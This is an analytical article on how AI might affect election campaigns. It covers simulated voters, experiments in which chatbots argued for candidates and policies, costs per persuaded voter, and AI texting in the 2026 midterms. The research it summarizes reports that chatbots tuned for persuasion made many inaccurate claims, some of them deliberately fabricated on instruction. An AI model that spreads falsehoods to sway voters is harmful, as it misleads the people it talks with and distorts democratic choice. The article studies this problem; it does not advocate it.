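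| Measure | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average error in favor of Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls were also inaccurate, and 14 races are too few to measure the gap between the methods precisely. Verasight also sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But the simulated voters were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, and campaigns would especially like to understand many of them.

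Simulations are most accurate on questions that pollsters ask often. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, whereas surveying ten times as many real people would cut the random error by about two thirds. Adding simulated people doesn't help much because they share the mistakes of the model that produces them.

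Simulated voters are less accurate for subgroups, especially small ones. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* summarizes the company's first experiments, in which estimates on common political questions came within 4 points for the whole population, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Pew Research Center, 2026), Smith reports that digital twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults.

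These errors don't always go in the same direction, so a campaign can't apply one standard correction. In Pew's research, simulated people exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Verasight's simulated Senate voters understated the differences between groups.

Detailed personas can even make the results worse. Researchers at Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, compared simulations with the answers of 996 Americans. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating individuals from their demographic characteristics produced three times as much error as asking the model for the overall result.

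### Predicting the effect of a message

A campaign choosing between ads needs to know how much each one would change people's views. A simulator could rank the ads correctly even if it were wrong about how many people support a candidate. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants' answers with and without each treatment in 70 American survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. It stayed high for experiments published after the model's training data ended, although the model overestimated the size of the effects.

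This is the best evidence for simulated voters, but choosing between similar ads is harder. The 70 experiments covered many subjects, and it is easier to tell a strong treatment from a weak one when they have little in common. If the effects of one campaign's ads varied only a fifth as much as the effects in the archive, and the model's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.85 to about 0.3. Practitioners also predict the effects of political messages poorly, so matching human forecasters is a modest achievement for such messages.

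Even a correlation of 0.3 could be valuable, because a language model can write and screen huge numbers of messages. The best of 1,000 messages is typically 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so choosing the message with the highest prediction would gain 3.24 × 0.3, or about 1 standard deviation. Testing five ads on 348 real people each and choosing the best would gain only 1.16 × 0.37, or about 0.4. This comparison assumes that the 1,000 messages differ as much as real ads do and that the simulator is equally reliable for unusual messages. The second assumption is doubtful, since a search through many messages tends to find ones the simulator overrates.

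In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured people's beliefs after each message in debates on subjects such as whether social media makes people stupid. About half of the people barely moved, while the others shifted substantially early on and then partly drifted back. An ordinary language model playing the person being persuaded did not reproduce these patterns and responded too readily to a naive persuader. A simulator that tracked several connected beliefs behaved more like a human. The choice of simulator also changed which AI persuader appeared best, so a campaign relying on a poor simulator could choose the wrong persuader.

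None of these studies compares a predicted effect with a change in real votes. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys* tests forecasts of election results, and the 70 experiments measure survey answers. According to *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), hardly any research has used language models even to predict which party people choose.

### What a chess simulator has that these lack

An election simulator as exact as the one AlphaZero used for chess would have to predict how a message changes each voter's opinion, how long the change lasts, whether the person votes, how the opponent responds, and what else is in the news. Simulated voters are mostly used to predict the change in opinion, and their predictions have substantial errors.

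Better language models may reduce the errors, and a company with a large archive of ad tests could train a model on it. But a model trained on survey tests can learn only about survey answers. To learn about votes, the company would need to run very large field experiments and pay for each new observation of real voters.

For now, a campaign can use simulated voters to narrow thousands of messages down to a few, then test those on real people. Even a simulator that ranks messages only slightly better than chance would help, as long as the campaign bases its final choice on the human results.

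## How far conversational AI changes opinions and actions in experiments

Unlike an advertisement, which gives everyone the same words, conversational AI can answer each person's questions and objections as they come up. Five studies published since December 2025 measured how these conversations affect people's opinions, intentions and actions. They mostly found larger changes in opinion than advertisements produce. But the only one that followed up after several months found that most of the change had gone, and none of them measured votes.

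### Chatbots that argued for candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran survey experiments with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' elections in 2025. Each participant went through four steps:

1. They rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 (strongly for one) to 100 (strongly for the other), and said whom they would vote for if the election were that day.
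2. They picked the policy issue that mattered most to them and wrote about it. Some of the Americans picked a personal quality, such as integrity, instead.
3. They exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for a randomly assigned candidate. In the American experiment, this meant three rounds of messages over about eight minutes.
4. They answered the questions about the candidates again.

In these experiments, Lin and colleagues compared people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the other's, without a neutral comparison group. The Canadian candidates were Liberal leader Mark Carney and Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre.

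| Election | Gap in candidate rating (points out of 100) | 95% confidence interval | Gap in intended votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

A gap of 10 points combines the effects of two chatbots that pulled in opposite directions. In Canada and Poland, each moved people about 5 points toward its candidate. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on the rating scale still prefers the same candidate, so a point on the scale isn't a percentage point of the vote.

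Press figures can make the results look larger. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points in Canada and Poland, but these were among opposition supporters, whose views had more room to shift. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that about one in ten respondents in those countries switched their intended vote, as did one in 25 in the United States. He added that intentions aren't the same as votes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the research, puts the American effect at around 2 to 3 points. One of the researchers told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect."

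Chatbots changed voting intentions more than advertisements usually do. Among people who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot, the share who said they would vote for her rose by 2.1 percentage points, and a pro-Trump chatbot raised his share by 1.4 points. The 2016 advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested moved voting intentions by an average of 0.7 points. The chatbots had two to three times the effect, but in conversations many times longer than an advertisement.

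The American effect may be the smallest because voters there already knew the most about the candidates. A Massachusetts experiment on a less familiar choice fits this explanation. Chatbots argued for or against a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, support was 22.7 points higher after talking with the chatbot that favored legalization than after talking with the one that opposed it. For people who already held strong views, the experiment also included a control conversation. Compared with that control, the chatbot that favored legalization raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points, although with only 99 people, the true effect could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

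Some of the chatbots also made supporters say they were more likely to vote. In the United States, people who talked to their own candidate's chatbot rated their chance of voting about 2 points higher than those who talked to the rival's. Among people who hadn't already said they were certain to vote, the difference was 4 to 5 points. There was no clear overall effect in Canada, and in Poland the effect appeared only among Trzaskowski's supporters.

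Lin and colleagues surveyed the Americans again more than a month later, and 84% of them answered. People whose ratings had changed right after the conversation still showed about a third of that change, which is why people often say that a third of the effect lasted. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from tracking individuals instead of comparing the randomly assigned groups. Someone who answered hastily at first and more carefully eight minutes later would count as lastingly persuaded even if the chatbot had no effect. Lin and colleagues think this kind of error is unlikely over such a short time. But when they compared the two groups directly, the gap in ratings was only about three quarters of a point and not statistically significant. Their experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

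Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. This reduced the gap in ratings from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. When told to avoid facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot moved his supporters 3.3 points toward his opponent.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested which changes to a chatbot make it more persuasive. Its three experiments involved 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot. They had to exchange at least two rounds of messages to get paid, but on average they stayed for seven rounds and nine minutes. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with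 those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. One month after a conversation with an earlier model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. These opinions were about single issues, many of which people had probably thought about much less than they had about Trump.

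The table shows how much several changes added to a chatbot's effect, which was usually between 7 and 11 points.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the reply with the best predicted effect, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the reply with the best predicted effect, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
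| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained a model after its initial training on text mattered more. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in this later training, and the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

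The researchers trained a separate model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. Training a chatbot to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect on its persuasiveness.

Predicting the effect of each reply gives developers a numerical score for training a chatbot, as AlphaZero had in chess, but this score reflects only survey answers. This training made a small open model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The method therefore isn't limited to the richest developers, and an advantage that depends on it would be hard to keep from rivals.

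Personal information added at most one point, however the researchers used it. This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its general ones.

### More claims and more errors

The researchers also gave the chatbots one of eight strategies. These included telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on asking questions and listening. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than giving the chatbot no particular strategy.

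Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. On average, a strategy that produced one more claim per conversation moved opinions by another 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and for 75% among models with commercial developers' own training.

The changes that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings the researchers compared with those of professionals, rated 81% of claims across all conversations as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the figure was 78% without instructions to use facts and 62% with them. Its claims were also less accurate than those of the older, less persuasive version.

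The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which almost seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim for the average chatbot in the experiments.

The errors don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand said that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Imitating successful conversations made chatbots more accurate without making them less persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to build a chatbot that is both highly persuasive and accurate, but a campaign that trains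 a chatbot only for persuasion can't be sure it will be accurate.

In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those for the left-leaning one, although the researchers had told both to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this happens because the models' knowledge is uneven. A campaign that uses such a chatbot risks embarrassing mistakes, and the risk may be greater for one party than for the other.

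### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with the kind of video campaigns use. In August 2025, they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Some participants first watched a 30-to-60-second video in favor, others talked to one of four chatbots that took the same side, and a placebo group watched something unrelated. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3.

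Other participants talked to chatbots that argued against a higher minimum wage. The chatbots changed opinions by 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement that Chen and colleagues had tested in an earlier, similar experiment. In total, 12,988 people took part.

The chatbots had much more time and many more words than an advertisement does. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant wrote 68, while a speaker can fit perhaps 150 words into a one-minute video. The experiment shows that a conversation with AI can have a larger effect than an advertisement, but it doesn't show that AI argues better than a person would in the same time.

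In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested four models on another 6,157 people. This time, the chatbots always argued against the participant's own view on one of the same two issues. Half of the chatbots had the instructions that had worked best in *The levers of political persuasion*, which were to use facts. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Model | No particular strategy | Told to use facts | Both combined |
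|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

The models' combined results ranked in the same order on both issues, but the instructions to use facts made GPT-5 only about half as persuasive. Chen and colleagues also found that chatbots were no more persuasive in conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers. People changed their minds more when the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a representative. This doesn't prove that the suggestion persuaded them, because a chatbot may suggest an action mainly when the person already seems to agree.

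These results are evidence against the idea that more information always makes AI more persuasive. Chen and colleagues point out that telling a chatbot to avoid facts, as Lin's team did, may also make it worse in other ways. The effect of the instructions may also depend on what a model does without them. A campaign would have to test its methods on each new model, since a method that made the previous model more persuasive could make the new one less so.

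### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants in the United Kingdom discussed one of ten policy issues by text with either an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, without being told which. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic.

The researchers tried to pit the AI against strong human persuaders. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a scale of 0 to 100,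 compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Number of people | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's 4.6-point lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within the same experiment. Its lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points. No individual human persuader did better than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

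The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practice against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After the coaching, they wrote longer messages with more claims, but their 1.0-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

In the most informative test, the researchers made the AI write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words.

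The AI therefore seems to outperform the best debaters because it can write more in the time available, not because it chooses better arguments or understands people better. In chess, by contrast, a program beats people while making the same number of moves as they do.

Slowing the AI down also reduced the number of claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. Across the 13 types of human and AI persuader in the first two experiments, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

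But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Judging by the reported increase, the debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and between four and five afterward. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. Human debaters may persuade more with each claim, or the length and speed of the messages may matter in some other way. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects.

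If AI's main advantage is volume, that advantage may shrink when people don't have to type. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, but most people can speak more than 100. On the phone or at the door, an AI can't talk much faster than a canvasser without becoming hard to follow. The researchers also blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, whereas a campaign volunteer texting voters can paste in a prepared answer. The volunteer still needs to have the right answer ready for every question, while a language model can write one immediately.

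Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). A campaign can't rely on voters to punish a chatbot for its mistakes during the conversation, although journalists and opponents may do so later.

In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This follow-up is better evidence of a lasting effect than the American one by Lin's team, because it compares randomly assigned groups. The remaining effect of AI is also hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers, since few people would keep that up for months.

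### Signing petitions and giving money

Campaigns also need people to act, by voting, donating or volunteering. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on eight causes, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments, 14,779 people in the United Kingdom talked for about seven minutes with an AI that either asked them to sign a petition or discussed something neutral. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to get updates from the organization.

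The AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. It also made people more likely to donate to the organization behind the petition. In the second experiment, the share who directed a donation to that organization rather than another charity rose by 6.1 points.

The methods that changed people's opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, the effects on support for the petition and on signing it had a correlation of 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, the correlation was 0.18. These numbers are imprecise because there were so few versions and strategies. For the first experiment, the true correlation could be between about −0.5 and 0.5. The data rule out a close link between the two effects but not a moderate one.

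Other results also suggest that opinions and actions respond to different things. The versions of the AI that participants said they learned more from also changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but they did not get more signatures (−0.15). In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, adding 16.2 percentage points to the share of people who signed. Helping people make a specific plan to sign added 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies added 23.7.

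The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. This resembles the difference between persuasion and mobilization. A chatbot that is very good at winning over opponents may therefore be a poor choice for getting supporters to vote, and an experiment that measures only opinions would not show this.

AI also raised more money than professionals. In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans*, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a company that had raised money for the same charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, using facts about what a donation achieves. About four and a half months later, when the researchers offered participants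 another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are easier than voting. Participants could do both at their screens within minutes of the conversation, whereas a voter may have to remember it for weeks, find the polling station and wait in line. The results make it plausible that AI could raise turnout, but to show it, researchers would need to run an experiment and check official voting records.

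### From a paid conversation to a vote

All of these participants were paid, but a campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot. If one in 50 people on a list does so, a 5-point effect on those people averages out to 0.1 points across the list. The people who agree may also differ from other voters. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian experiment, Lin and colleagues found larger effects among participants who trusted AI more.

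The setting may also have made participants less suspicious than voters would be. Lin and colleagues report that they told the American participants the AI was neutral and non-judgmental, and explained its real purpose only afterward, although Nature Asia's press release about the election experiments, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A campaign's chatbot would often have a candidate's name on it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they believed it was politically biased. This might weaken a campaign's chatbot too, although the experiment didn't involve candidates.

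Comparing AI with a neutral conversation is useful for measuring the full effect of a conversation, but it usually overstates what a campaign would gain, because a voter who doesn't talk to the AI may hear from a canvasser instead. In the British experiments, AI moved opinions about 13 points more than a neutral conversation did, but only about 6 points more than a professional canvasser did. A campaign that replaced its canvassers' text conversations with AI would gain about 6 points per conversation, though it could probably hold many more conversations.

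Opposing campaigns can both use chatbots. Lin and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing this because they included chatbots for both candidates, but each participant talked to only one. If every voter talked to both, the effects might largely cancel out, or the second chatbot might correct the first one's errors. Either way, one side's advantage would depend on the difference between the two chatbots or on which side reached more people.

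Most of the results also rely on what people said immediately afterward. Some participants may have reported a change to please the researchers, and others may have changed their minds only briefly. A campaign could hold its conversations in the last days before an election so that the effects have less time to fade, but Kalla and Broockman found that personal contact had the least effect in that period.

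## From experimental effects to election results

A chatbot can change many minds in an experiment and still do little for a campaign, because most voters may never talk to it. The campaign's gain depends on how many people the message reaches, how far it moves each of them, how much of that effect lasts until election day, and what the rival does:

change in margin = 2 × *r* × *e* × *s* − the rival's gain

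Here *r* is the share of voters who get the message, *e* is its immediate effect on their support for the candidate in percentage points, and *s* is the share of that effect that lasts. The 2 is there because each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes.

Suppose 5 million people vote in a tied race, and a conversation with a chatbot raises support for one candidate by 8 points at first. If three eighths of that effect lasts, three of every 100 people who talk to the chatbot vote for that candidate instead of the rival. The last column of the table gives the win probability from the earlier formula, with σ = 4.

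| Share of voters who talk to the chatbot | Conversations | Voters who switch | Change in margin (points) | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.12 | 51% |
| 10% | 500,000 | 15,000 | 0.6 | 56% |
| 30% | 1,500,000 | 45,000 | 1.8 | 67% |

Because the formula multiplies its terms, a better chatbot helps most when a campaign already reaches many people. Doubling the lasting effect to 6 points would raise the win probability from 51% to 52% at a reach of 2%, but from 67% to 82% at a reach of 30%.

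Assuming that three eighths of the effect lasts may be too optimistic for conversations held early in a campaign. In the British follow-up, only about 15% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. At that rate, the lasting effect would be 1.2 points, and even reaching 30% of voters would raise the win probability only to 57%.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a campaign would pay to persuade one person with a chatbot and with advertisements. It begins with a survey experiment on 5,198 Americans about in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the policy, others talked to a chatbot that took the same side, and the rest formed a placebo group. The video and the chatbot each raised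 support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and five weeks later the effect of each had fallen to about 5 points. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or as a human.

A second experiment, with 5,267 people and three policy issues, compared a newer chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It found no consistent advantage for the chatbot. The later experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, which used models from mid-2025 onward, did find one.

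To estimate the cost of persuading someone with advertisements, the researchers reasoned as follows:

1. People pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in a paid survey. Twelve experts guessed how much of the survey effect would survive for YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. Their median answer was 14%, and their answers ranged from 1% to 60%.
2. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, since real campaign effects are often tiny and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. A lasting effect of 5 points then becomes 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000.
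3. Campaign professionals said that showing an advertisement 1,000 times had cost them about $50 in the 2024 election. Showing it 2,000 times, and so persuading one person, would cost $100.

The researchers tried three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot. They assumed that each conversation would have the full lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so 20 conversations would persuade one person.

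| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the language model cost about 5 cents per conversation. The campaign spends nearly all the money on getting people to talk to the model, so cheaper AI would barely change these figures.

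The estimates favor the chatbot by assuming that it keeps 100% of its survey effect while advertisements keep only 1%. Some gap is reasonable because a person who chooses to type replies is paying attention. But if advertisements kept 14% of their effect, as the median expert expected, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The chatbot would lose its advantage even over the $100 estimate for advertisements if it kept less than about half of its effect with survey-takers, or less than about three quarters with people who came through unpaid advertisements. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific's users engaged more with the chatbot than people from Facebook and Instagram did.

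A "persuaded voter" here is also someone who changed their mind about a policy. If a chatbot moved presidential votes by only 2.1 points, as the pro-Harris one did, and the same share of that effect lasted as in the tuition experiment, each vote would cost about $300 to $460. That is close to the $365 per vote for television advertising in a presidential race.

Better models could lower the cost. In the 2026 comparison on the same tuition policy, chatbots had an immediate effect of 20.3 points. If that effect fades at the same rate, persuading someone on this issue would cost about $31 to $47 instead of $48 to $74.

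### The difficulty of reaching more people

Chen and colleagues concluded that campaigns could expand advertising much more easily than chatbot conversations. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States. If all of them talked to the chatbot, it would persuade about 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

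However, these numbers do not show that advertising persuades more people. The researchers estimate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people but would gain only 21,000 votes, about the same as the chatbot's total. That estimate assumes advertising keeps 1% of its survey effect, and advertising scales much better than the chatbot only if it keeps more. At 14%, the same month would gain about 294,000 votes.

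This method looks unable to reach a large share of the voters in one place, however much a campaign spends. In the race with 5 million voters, 1.5 million conversations would require about 170 million people to see the advertisement. If every voter saw it once and responded at the same rate, the campaign would get about 44,000 conversations, and a lasting effect of 5 points would change the margin by only 0.09 points.

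The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that an ordinary message that spreads widely will usually have more effect than an excellent one that does not. Digital content with high exposure often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The advertisement tests fit this pattern, since ads commonly worked only about 50% better or worse than average.

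Conversational AI is a partial exception, because it can be far more persuasive than an advertisement that people half watch. Under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, it is 100 times as persuasive. But if only one person in 100 will talk to it, the two methods gain the same number of votes. Reaching more people also usually costs money, but a campaign that can't afford to do so can still try to persuade more of the people it already reaches.

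The first candidates to use AI may get most of their benefit from publicity. In Tokyo's 2024 election for governor, the engineer Takahiro Anno ran as an independent and used an AI version of himself to answer voters' questions online. It answered about 8,600, and he came fifth of 56 candidates with more than 150,000 votes. Even if every question had come from a different voter, the AI would have reached only about one voter in 800. Anno's other activities and news coverage of his unusual campaign probably mattered much more.

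Former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison before Pakistan's February 2024 election, so his party reached voters with speeches in an AI-generated copy of his voice. Candidates the party backed won more seats than any other group. Khan was already very popular, so it is hard to tell from the result how many votes the AI voice gained.

General-purpose assistants already have the audience that campaign chatbots lack. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six of them had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A campaign cannot make these assistants argue for its candidate, but the companies that run them could influence what millions of people read without recruiting users.

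### How voters react to AI outreach

People might avoid a campaign's chatbot, or think less of the campaign for using one. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested both possibilities with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each participant named an issue that mattered to them and read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it. The description randomly varied whether a human or an AI chatbot would contact people, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. Participants then rated the outreach on seven-point scales.

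| Judgment | AI instead of a human, US | AI instead of a human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
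| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

AI significantly worsened every judgment except willingness to take part, which hardly changed. It lowered people's view of the organization by about 0.4 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for changing one word about who does the talking. People who saw AI as generally risky reacted more strongly.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected AI to make attempts at persuasion seem even worse, but it didn't. In the UK, several of the penalties for using AI were smaller when the campaign was trying to persuade. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to an AI than to a human, so a chatbot may reach some people a canvasser would not.

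The results on willingness are a weak guide to what voters would do. Participants rated an imaginary invitation, and their average answer was near the middle of the scale. In contrast, about 1% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement had a conversation. All the participants were also considering a campaign that opposed them on an important issue, and supporters may be more forgiving.

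A worse opinion of the campaign could matter more than a lower response rate, because people who never talk to the chatbot can still hear about it. Suppose 1% of voters talk to it and move 5 points toward the candidate, while 50% learn from the news that the campaign uses AI and move 0.1 points away. The gain and loss would cancel out. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch didn't measure votes, so the real loss might be larger, or zero.

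### When the rival has the same tools

If both campaigns reach 30% of voters with chatbots that have a lasting effect of 3 points, each gains 1.8 points of margin from its own chatbot and loses 1.8 to the other's. As with television advertising, the two effects cancel out, but if one campaign gave up its chatbot, its probability of winning would fall to 33%.

Smaller differences between the two sides' use of AI also matter less than the total effect of AI might suggest. If one side's chatbot has a lasting effect of 3 points and the other's has 2.5, the side with the better chatbot gains a net 0.3 points and has a 53% chance of winning. If the chatbots are equally good but one side reaches 30% of voters and the other 20%, the side that reaches more voters gains a net 0.6 points and has a 56% chance of winning. So the effects may not cancel out even when both sides have equal access to AI,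 because the richer campaign can buy more exposure.

The software itself is unlikely to stay exclusive for long. The Express Tribune (2026) quotes the Republican strategist Brady Smith as saying AI is cheap and accessible enough for local groups and candidates for minor offices. In Virginia, for example, a county Republican committee released three AI-generated advertisements attacking the governor.

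In 2026, Republicans adopted AI faster than Democrats, according to experts interviewed for NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). The Republican strategist Eric Wilson suggested that Democrats face more opposition to AI from their own side, over its effects on the environment and on workers. Any advantage this gave Republicans could disappear once Democrats overcome their reluctance, but it could still win Republicans an election held before then.

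### AI text conversations in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 American midterm elections, some campaigns used AI to text with voters. Typically, a person writes the opening message, and a language model takes over when the voter replies. The campaign gives the model approved material and instructions on how to respond, and the model records which issues the voter cares about. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some are used to change voters' minds, while others are used mainly to collect opinions.

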